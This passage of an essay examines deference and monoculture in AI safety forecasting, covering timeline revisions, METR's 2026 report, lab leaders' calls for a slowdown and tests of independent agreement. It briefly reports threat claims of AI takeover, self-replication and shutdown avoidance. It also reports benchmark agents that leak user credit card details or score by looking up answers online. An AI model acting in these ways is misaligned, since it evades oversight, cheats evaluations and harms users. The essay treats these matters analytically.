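He also decided to be slower to dismiss arguments for lacking expert endorsements, and to give more weight to those attracting attention among the relevant effective altruists. This would probably help him notice the next neglected danger sooner, but it would also tie the main funder's opinions more closely to those of the community it paid.

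### Cotra's dates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median forecast of about 2050 became the best-known date in the field, but some people had moved towards later dates before she published it. In 2017, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute independently drew curves of when they expected AGI. According to a participant who replied to Yudkowsky, the eight medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. By 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute, was confident that the wider community had, on average, become less gloomy over the previous three years and less inclined to expect very short timelines or a sudden leap in AI abilities. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he doubted that new evidence fully explained the shift. If he was right, Cotra's report put numbers on an opinion that was already spreading, partly for social reasons.

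In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), was that she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because AI would then improve itself much faster. She also thought developers might manage this with training on short tasks, which takes less compute, and she had seen AI improve faster than forecasters expected on some tests.

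The people around her had shortened their timelines before she did. She wrote that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong over those two years, and that her new median might be close to that of the people she spent most time with, or still later. She had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although almost everyone outside her circle would have said they were too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about those outsiders' objections than she should have been. The people pressing her to shorten her timelines might themselves have been deferring to her, the most-cited forecaster in the field. She was also reluctant to change her estimate by much, because a large change would make her earlier judgment look worse.

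One commenter on the update noticed that Cotra, people at MIRI and users of Metaculus gave very different arguments but quite similar median years. Different premises don't usually lead to such similar dates, so some of these forecasters may have fitted their arguments to a date that already seemed normal. Two months later, Clarke's survey found that respondents deferred to Cotra more than to anyone else, but it didn't record whether they had changed their dates when she changed hers.

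Cotra's timelines have since shortened again. In January 2026, by then working at METR, she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By early March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could already handle tasks of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated within the year. Several other forecasters, including some who usually expected faster progress than she did, told her this seemed a bit high, but after the new results she thought it was about right. On that question she gave a measurement more weight than her peers' opinions, though the measurement came from her own employer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she told Asterisk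 that AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years.

### MIRI's call for a halt

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research on making powerful AI safe. In a January 2024 strategy update, it put policy and public communication ahead of that research. It thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to the general public in a 2025 book.

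Hardly anyone with a large budget followed MIRI's turn. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, wrote that his own inside view had resembled Yudkowsky's warning since 2010, so MIRI's turn can't have produced it. Open Philanthropy as a whole did not begin to campaign for a halt. Yet Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the safety community has no unifying text but does have a central figure in Yudkowsky. They may have an interest in describing it this way, because members of that community have attacked Mechanize, the company they founded, and a movement with one leader is easier to answer than one with many. Yudkowsky does seem central to which dangers people discuss, but he had much less influence on what they wanted done.

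Support for a pause grew in 2026, more than two years after MIRI's announcement. The people who began supporting one that November, including Paul Christiano, mostly cited new evidence about how fast AI was improving, so deference to MIRI is a poor explanation. MIRI's years of argument may still have made a halt easier to consider once that evidence arrived, but the order in which people changed their views can't reveal such a slow influence.

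### The AI 2027 team

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told AXRP that the scenario's dates were similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed its forecast back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers had compared the team's old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. The two can differ by years within a single forecast. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, all earlier years a combined 5%, and each of the next eight years 10% has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. Anyone who deferred to the team but relied on newspapers for its views would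 have reacted to a reported change that was partly an error.

The team's later updates show shorter forecasts, though for two different milestones:

| Forecast as of | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | A lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
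| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The stated reasons for the changes were mostly measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's newer data and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. The project gave only a little weight to the views of lab researchers who expected automated research even sooner, because many other researchers disagreed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%.

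The August update contains a rare case of a forecaster specifying where he deferred to others. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed and would be able to replace them once it made them about 20 times as fast as they were unaided. The gain over unaided speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling about every 3.6 months, but AI Futures Project reports that he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. At 3.6 months per doubling, the replacement date is around November 2027, and at five months it is around May 2028. Deference therefore moved his forecast later by up to six months. Treating Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three independent forecasters would count some of the same caution more than once.

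### One report in November

On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the main finding was that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

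Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned these figures into a forecast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the team, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by that month. All the authors now expected AI that could replace a lab's best researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they called for a pause. They named METR's report as the biggest single influence. The conclusion is sensitive to METR's estimate, because if progress were only 1.1 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.08 times as fast, which is almost no effect.

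Other people changed their views within days. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the reactions, reports that Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others were sceptical. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and complained that people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

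This looks like shared evidence, since people changed their views together and named the same source. But it was only one source, and most of them had to take part of it on trust, because METR removed from the public version its specific evidence that faster growth in training computation could not explain the speed-up. METR's data and interviews also came from Anthropic. People had good reason to believe METR more readily than a lab's own announcements, but if METR was wrong, everyone who relied on it was wrong too. Christiano was not an outsider either, since he had launched the project that became METR.

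### Berger's admission

In March 2026, during an earlier wave of revisions, Alexander Berger said that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had. Cotra had published her revision a week before, and the AI 2027 revision came three weeks after his statement. All three cited METR's measurements and Claude Opus 4.6. In the Coefficient Giving letter, Berger wrote that he had started each of the previous few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and had been wrong each time. He also warned that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is how financial bubbles form.

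Berger's organization had already made preparing for short timelines one of its goals in early 2025, before he made his change of view public. By the time of his letter, a senior colleague, Claire Zabel, was building a team to do it. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left during 2025, so Berger became more convinced of short timelines as some of the colleagues best placed to persuade him were leaving. That is weak evidence against the idea that he simply adopted his colleagues' views. It is too early to tell how many grantees shortened their timelines because he did. His organization's funding and a year of AI news would both have given them reasons to.

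Berger's claim about who predicted better is also only partly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated that year's progress, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts on tests of AI ability. On those questions, people with short timelines probably did worse than others, but they did better than someone who expected a slowdown, which was Berger's comparison.

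Visible AI progress is the main confounder for everyone who changed their views in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists causes including a surge in AI companies' revenue, METR's graph, a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI was starting to help build itself. It also includes evidence on the other side, such as AI's continuing failure to run a business. Anyone following the news could have shortened their timelines that spring without hearing of Berger or Cotra.

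### Amodei calls for a slowdown

Anthropic's strategy had long been to stay at the frontier and show rivals that a company could build AI responsibly. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that this was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as saying he had become convinced of this "over the last few months", because work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

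Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei that day. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the whole sequence took nine hours. Musk and Altman are unlikely to take their opinions from a competitor, so their quick agreement probably wasn't deference, although the simple test would count it as such.

A better explanation is that each had been waiting for someone else to speak. Suppose four chief executives would all prefer to slow down, but each will say so only after a rival has, because a company that slows down alone loses customers. They could all stay silent for years, but once one speaks, the others can follow within hours without learning anything new about AI. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said in January that they would favour a slower pace. So the quick replies probably reflect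 views that these men already held, or wanted the public to think they held.

Amodei, too, moved after others had. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Then, a few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei may have been responding to his staff, to the same internal evidence that worried them, or to the bad publicity. Outsiders can't separate these explanations, because employees and executives saw the same unreleased models.

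It is also unclear how much Amodei changed his mind. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed hard to reconcile with wanting to slow down. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropping a commitment to stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that some of these were mistakes but said that many of the others followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting a Californian AI law when regulation was unpopular. This is a reasonable defence of his consistency, but it also weakens the case that his September essay was a change of view.

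### The break with Anthropic

Criticism of Anthropic from people in AI safety grew harsher in the weeks after Amodei's essay, which should have reassured them if they simply deferred to the company's leaders. Many had good reason to trust Anthropic. Nolan describes the safety community as one of the company's closest allies for most of its history, and most of its early employees came from that community. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, who spoke, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human control. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to making companies compete on safety.

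This is good evidence against simple deference to the lab. The critics had moved away from a leader whose views were getting closer to theirs, and they cited the company's actions, not another authority's opinion of it. Some of them may have been following Coxon, whose resignation made headlines around the world, but he had worked inside two labs and could report things that most of them couldn't see.

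Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, criticised Anthropic on the same day as the protest, which made defying the company less risky. The protesters still agreed with many people at Anthropic that AI systems able to build better AI systems are close, and the ban they wanted on such systems is urgent only if that is true.

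## Tests for telling earned agreement from monoculture

Anthropic's critics and its staff may both think self-improving AI is close because the evidence shows it, or because they learned it from the same people. Five tests can help an outsider decide which explanation better fits agreement on a claim. They show how much the agreement adds to the reasons people give, but not whether the claim is true.

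| Test | Procedure | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim | Follow citations and conversations back to the people who examined the evidence, and count them | Several separate sources, some of them outside the field |
| Collect independent impressions | Ask for written answers and reasons before people discuss the question | The answers already agree, for different reasons |
| Compare outsiders | Put the same question to people with other funders and other training | They reach a similar answer without relying on the field's work |
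| Look for the dissenter | Pick a specific objection and find out whether anyone could get a salary and an audience for making it | People have made it at length and kept their funding |
| Check past forecasts | List dated predictions by believers and sceptics and compare them with events | Believers did better on several unrelated questions |

Two of the field's most common claims make good test cases. One is that transformative AI may come soon, and the other is that evaluations are a leading remedy for its dangers.

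### Tracing the claims

Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, in which Berger admitted that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had, links to seven accounts of AI progress and how well people foresaw it. They are a post by Cotra, an 80,000 Hours podcast, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, METR's chart, a Forecasting Research Institute study of forecasting accuracy, and two reports of software that Anthropic's model Claude wrote or helped write. Cotra had recently left Berger's staff, and Coefficient Giving has funded both Epoch AI and the institute. The post and the podcast mostly interpret other people's data, and the other five links lead to about four bodies of evidence.

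Some of the evidence that AI is improving quickly comes from people with no stake in the field. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad write their problems for teenagers, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard on them in July 2025. The claim of rapid improvement therefore passes the test of independent evidence. The claim that AI will soon transform the world also depends on showing that better test scores will lead to economic change, and most of the detailed arguments for that come from Cotra, Davidson, Kokotajlo and a few others who read one another's drafts.

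Evaluations are weaker evidence of independent agreement, because several share a funder. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that it supported both Cybench, a test of hacking ability made at Stanford and adopted by national AI safety institutes, and LAB-Bench, a test of biological skills that developers use in pre-release checks. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), which tests whether AI can do AI research, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and advice from Cotra, Davidson and Lifland. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents by a team at Princeton, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and free use of OpenAI's models. The same funder therefore helped pay for tests that government institutes, a Stanford laboratory and the Princeton team used or built. A minister who didn't know this might infer that all three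 had separately decided that testing AI matters.

Tracing views to their sources can also make agreement look weaker than it is. Everyone who accepts a mathematical proof got it from its author, but each person who checked it adds evidence that it is correct. Researchers who took Open Philanthropy's money to build a test may have wanted to build it anyway. Tracing also misses much of what people learn from one another in conversations that leave no citation.

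### Asking before people talk

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders can't be treated as a record of independent impressions, because some attendees may have read the memos before answering. The curves for AGI's arrival that staff at the Future of Humanity Institute drew separately in 2017 are closer to independent impressions, and the staff chose different dates even though they worked at the same small institute. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with the larger field of 2026.

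When testing agreement on evaluations, the wording of the question matters a lot. People asked to rank five remedies that include evaluations learn from the list that evaluations are a serious candidate. It would be better to ask each person an open-ended question about how they would spend $100 million to make AI go well. If most of them proposed evaluations and gave different reasons, the agreement would pass this test as earned. Nobody seems to have tried this either.

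Even a well-run survey can mislead, because people may not notice which of their reasons they took on trust from years of reading. A commenter on Clarke's post about deference suggested measuring it directly. A researcher would ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and ask again. If the two people have separate evidence and would each put the claim at 50% without it, they should multiply their odds. A person at 40% (odds of 2 to 3) who meets an equally reliable judge at 80% (4 to 1) should move to 8 to 3, or 73%. Someone who jumps to 80% has adopted the other person's number. The researcher could also attribute the same estimate to an expert for some participants and to a layperson for others. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the attribution affected them.

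### The 2022 tournament

A survey of specialists alone can't show whether they formed a belief by studying the subject or chose the subject because they already held the belief. Another commenter on Clarke's post pointed to religion, where 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Comparing specialists with outsiders at least shows how large such a gap is.

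The best comparison for AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone before discussing them in teams.

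| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, and Longterm Wiki reports that few people changed their views. After months of argument, with money for those who argued best, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

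Open Philanthropy funds the institute, so the tournament was not fully independent of the field. But a funder worried about AI is unlikely to have wanted this result, and the institute still published it prominently.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive method with a smaller group. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the inquiry together, with 22 carefully chosen superforecasters and experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The participants looked for "crux" questions, whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's report on the project, gives the final median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Both medians had moved only slightly.

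The sceptics had understood the arguments, and the two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years. They disagreed more about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. When the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides would treat that result as evidence, which supports using evaluations to settle arguments. But even this crux would have closed only a small part of the gap between them.

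If weeks of careful argument barely move a sceptical outsider, argument alone probably doesn't explain why people inside the field agree so much about the danger. Selection into the field and years of contact with people who already believed in the danger are more likely causes. But the sceptics may also have been too stubborn, so the comparison can't show which side is wrong.

### Two outside positions from November 2026

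On 10 November 2026 three well-known critics of the field's forecasts announced a new research organization, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and institutions to set the pace of change in society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait for clinical trials, so the researchers want to study how to make trials faster.

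They therefore largely accept the claim about transformative AI if it means that AI systems will soon be able to do remarkable things, but reject it if it means that society will be transformed within a few years. Two people who both say "transformative AI may come soon" could disagree in the same way without noticing.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. So they support evaluations as measurements, but put more weight on resilience as a remedy, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI systems that anyone can obtain.

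Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position outside the field's usual forums, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. But they also co-wrote *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which had a grant from Open Philanthropy, so they are not fully independent of the field. In November 2025 they and members of the AI 2027 team wrote down what they agreed on, including independent audits and more openness from developers, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). Agreement between such different camps is a good sign for evaluations, but a jointly written article is only one source, and this one was written to find common ground.

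Six days after the STABL announcement, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion and might even threaten human survival. On 27 November, the journal's website repeated the passage in a shortened version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so counting both articles would count one opinion twice.

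No American foundation funds Qiushi, and nobody gets a post there through their reputation on LessWrong, so it is about as independent in funding and selection as a source can be. But the argument probably wasn't new to the essay's author. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where officials were already preparing for some of the same risks. Less than three weeks before the essay, the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a French advocate of AI safety. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he cites a 20% risk that AI destroys humanity and attributes the figure to leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

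The warning of a danger that crosses borders also helps Qing Yuan's political case. Qing Yuan argues that no country can contain these dangers alone, then criticises export controls and small groups of countries that bypass the United Nations. The essay gives no evidence for the signs it mentions and no date, so it adds a little support for the claim that loss of control deserves attention and almost none for short timelines. It is, if anything, discouraging about evaluations. Qing Yuan writes that it is hard to predict with traditional assessment methods what advanced agents will be able to do, and that countries do not recognise one another's standards for auditing algorithms.

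### Could a dissenter get paid and heard?

People who doubt that transformative AI is near can make a living, so the claim about timelines passes this test fairly well. Universities employ many such people, Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest paid several, and Kapoor and his colleagues received a grant from Open Philanthropy while disagreeing with much of what it believed. That grant is weaker evidence than it looks, because it paid for comparing AI agents, which Open Philanthropy wanted done, not for arguing that its forecasts were wrong.

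Evaluations attract two opposite objections. One is that they matter less than resilience or ordinary regulation, and an academic can easily say so. The other is that they give companies a respectable reason to keep building systems that nobody should build. Someone who wants to spend five years on the second objection needs a funder willing to oppose the labs, and can't expect a job from an evaluator or a lab. MIRI and the groups that campaign for a pause are among the few places where this person could work.

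Critics also need to reach the public, and the AI safety movement supports some of the outlets that cover AI. Transformer is mainly funded by Open Philanthropy, though it keeps editorial control and says it wants a range of opinions. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the movement is also paying for coverage of AI. Reporters funded this way may well write critical stories, as Transformer did about the field's insularity. A critic who wants to avoid outlets the movement supports can still go to the general press.

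This test most often misleads because it misses dissenters who gave up. Ten well-funded critics might be the only critics there have ever been, or the ten who remain from a hundred. To find out, researchers would have to ask both people who left the field and people whose proposals failed what they had wanted to argue.

### Checking the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

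| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, probably explains all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

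The experts' optimism about technology made them less accurate on some questions outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who expect fast change will look wise about a technology that changes fast, so a good record on AI is better evidence if the same people also predicted which technologies would disappoint.

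The institute found no meaningful link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Before the answers were known, participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts had tended to give lower estimates of risk. That seemed to favour the sceptics, but the accuracy results have not confirmed it. So the claim that AI would improve quickly passes this test, but the record is little evidence of whether transformation or catastrophe is near.

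Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, and neither did the median of everyone's forecasts. The median was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, as one would hope if people's mistakes were partly independent.

More forecasting questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will depend partly on the judgment of one of the field's founders, so it is a poor test of whether the field is right.

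Summaries of forecasts need checking too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's February 2026 summary of a newer survey made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's ability to forecast, while the full report was more cautious. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but readers can compare the summary with the full report.

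The relevant predictions about evaluations are that tests will reveal dangerous abilities in time and that companies will act on the results. The first has held up reasonably well. In 2025, tests showed AI passing a threshold in virology that most experts in another of the institute's studies had not expected before 2030. OpenAI assessed GPT-5 at its "High" level of risk for biological and chemical misuse. The second has done worse, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if safety was in doubt.

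The tests are also becoming too easy. Berger's letter mentions that METR was struggling to continue its measurements because models had nearly mastered its tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the same problem with CORE-Bench, which checks whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Some agents solved every problem in one set, but the set was so small that their true success rate could have been as low as 83%. Identical scores can also hide large differences. The same model scored 82.1% with each of two sets of supporting software, but its results differed on 12 of 39 tasks.

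*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives a more worrying example. On tests of web browsing, an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. Some agents scored well by finding the answers online. Evaluation builders discovered these faults by reading the agents' records, so they can correct the method, but a government that looked only at the scores would have missed them.

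### Matching remedies to faults

Limiting the share of a grantee's budget that can come from one funder mainly reduces the grantee's fear of offending that funder. An organization that gets 40% of its money from Good Ventures can survive offending it, but one that gets 90% probably can't. The limit also gives other donors more power. Under a 40% limit, a grantee can accept $2 from Good Ventures for every $3 it raises elsewhere, so a grantee with no other donors can accept nothing. That would hurt unpopular groups most, because they are the most likely to have only one supporter, so a funder that wants more dissent should waive the limit for them.

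Regranting helps when a funder's staff don't hear about good projects. According to Longterm Wiki, the Manifund platform gives experts $50,000 to $400,000 each to pass on and can pay a grant within a week. Regranting does little about shared judgment if the funder chooses experts it already trusts, as the FTX Future Fund did. Letting outside bodies such as academic societies nominate some of the experts would address that, but it would also lead to more grants that the funder thinks foolish.

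Hardly anyone earns a living from criticism. Prizes are paid only after the work is done, and only if the judges like it. The judges usually work for the organization being criticized. A three-year salary, paid through a third party and without letting the funder choose the topic, would attract people who can't afford to work unpaid in the hope of a prize. The adversarial collaboration suggests also requiring the critic and funder to write down in advance which findings would change their minds. Otherwise the funder can praise the critic's work and change nothing.

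Partial lotteries deal with reviewers' shared tastes. Suppose 60 proposals pass a quality check, 12 of them challenge the field's main assumptions, and the funder can afford 30. Reviewers who prefer familiar ideas might choose only three of the 12. A lottery among the 60 would select six of them on average. But the lottery can't help people who failed the quality check because a reviewer mistook disagreement for bad reasoning, or people who never applied.

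The easiest remedy is for people to say whom they are deferring to, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Clarke suggests saying "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", for example, or admitting to having spent half an hour putting one's own numbers into Cotra's model. Some people will resist. One commenter on Clarke's post had asked people where their timelines came from and often got no answer. Conference organisers and survey writers could make the question routine by including it whenever they ask about dates. This would not correct the field's errors, but it would let outsiders see how few people had made them.

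### Would it help to talk less?

All of these remedies leave researchers free to share everything they learn. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that sharing less can sometimes make a group more likely to find the truth. His model works as follows:

1. Researchers choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know that.
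2. Each starts with a random opinion of the new method and uses whichever method they think is better.
3. After each round they update their opinions rationally, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. If everyone comes to prefer the old method, nobody tests the new one again, and the group is stuck with its mistake.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each person hears only from two neighbours, with a network in which everyone hears from everyone. The ring took longer to settle on a method but more often chose the better one. When everyone sees the same unlucky early results, they may all give up on the new method. In a ring, those results spread slowly, and someone is usually still testing the new method when better results arrive.

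Researchers are less likely to all abandon a good idea if they don't all rely on the same study. As a simplified example, suppose that the first study of a good idea is discouraging one time in three, and that everyone who reads a discouraging study gives up. If ten researchers all read the same study, the chance that they all give up is one in three. If they split into two groups, each with its own first study, the chance falls to one in nine, and with five groups it is one in 243. The groups still have to compare results eventually, or those who gave up will never learn that they were wrong.

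In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that stubbornness, like limited communication, can keep researchers from agreeing too early. If they start with strong opinions, a few bad results won't make them all abandon an approach, even if they share every result. But stubborn researchers who also communicate little may disagree for too long. A field already full of confident people therefore has less reason to limit communication between them.

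Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model with many more combinations of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and two methods that were almost equally good. Otherwise, it made little difference to whether the group was right, and well-connected groups reached an answer sooner. In the simplified calculation, if the first study misled people only one time in a thousand, splitting into two groups would reduce the chance of losing the idea from 0.1% to 0.0001%, which hardly justifies the delay. Rosenstock and her colleagues question whether such models can guide real scientific communities at all.

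Zollman's model fits research on remedies better than it fits forecasts of AI timelines. AI companies release new models and METR tests them whatever anyone believes about timelines, so a mistaken consensus on dates would not stop new evidence from arriving, and forecasters lose little by sharing it. But if everyone decides that evaluations are the best remedy, few people will work on the alternatives, and there will be little evidence about whether those would have been better. Few researchers work on remedies and their results are noisy, so this may be one of the hard problems on which some separation between them helps.

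Keeping teams separate takes time, and people who expect powerful AI within a few years will be reluctant to accept the delay. A modest version would fund two or three teams separately to work on the same danger for six months before they compare conclusions, with anything urgent shared immediately. If one team abandoned a promising idea after an unlucky experiment, the others might still be working on it.
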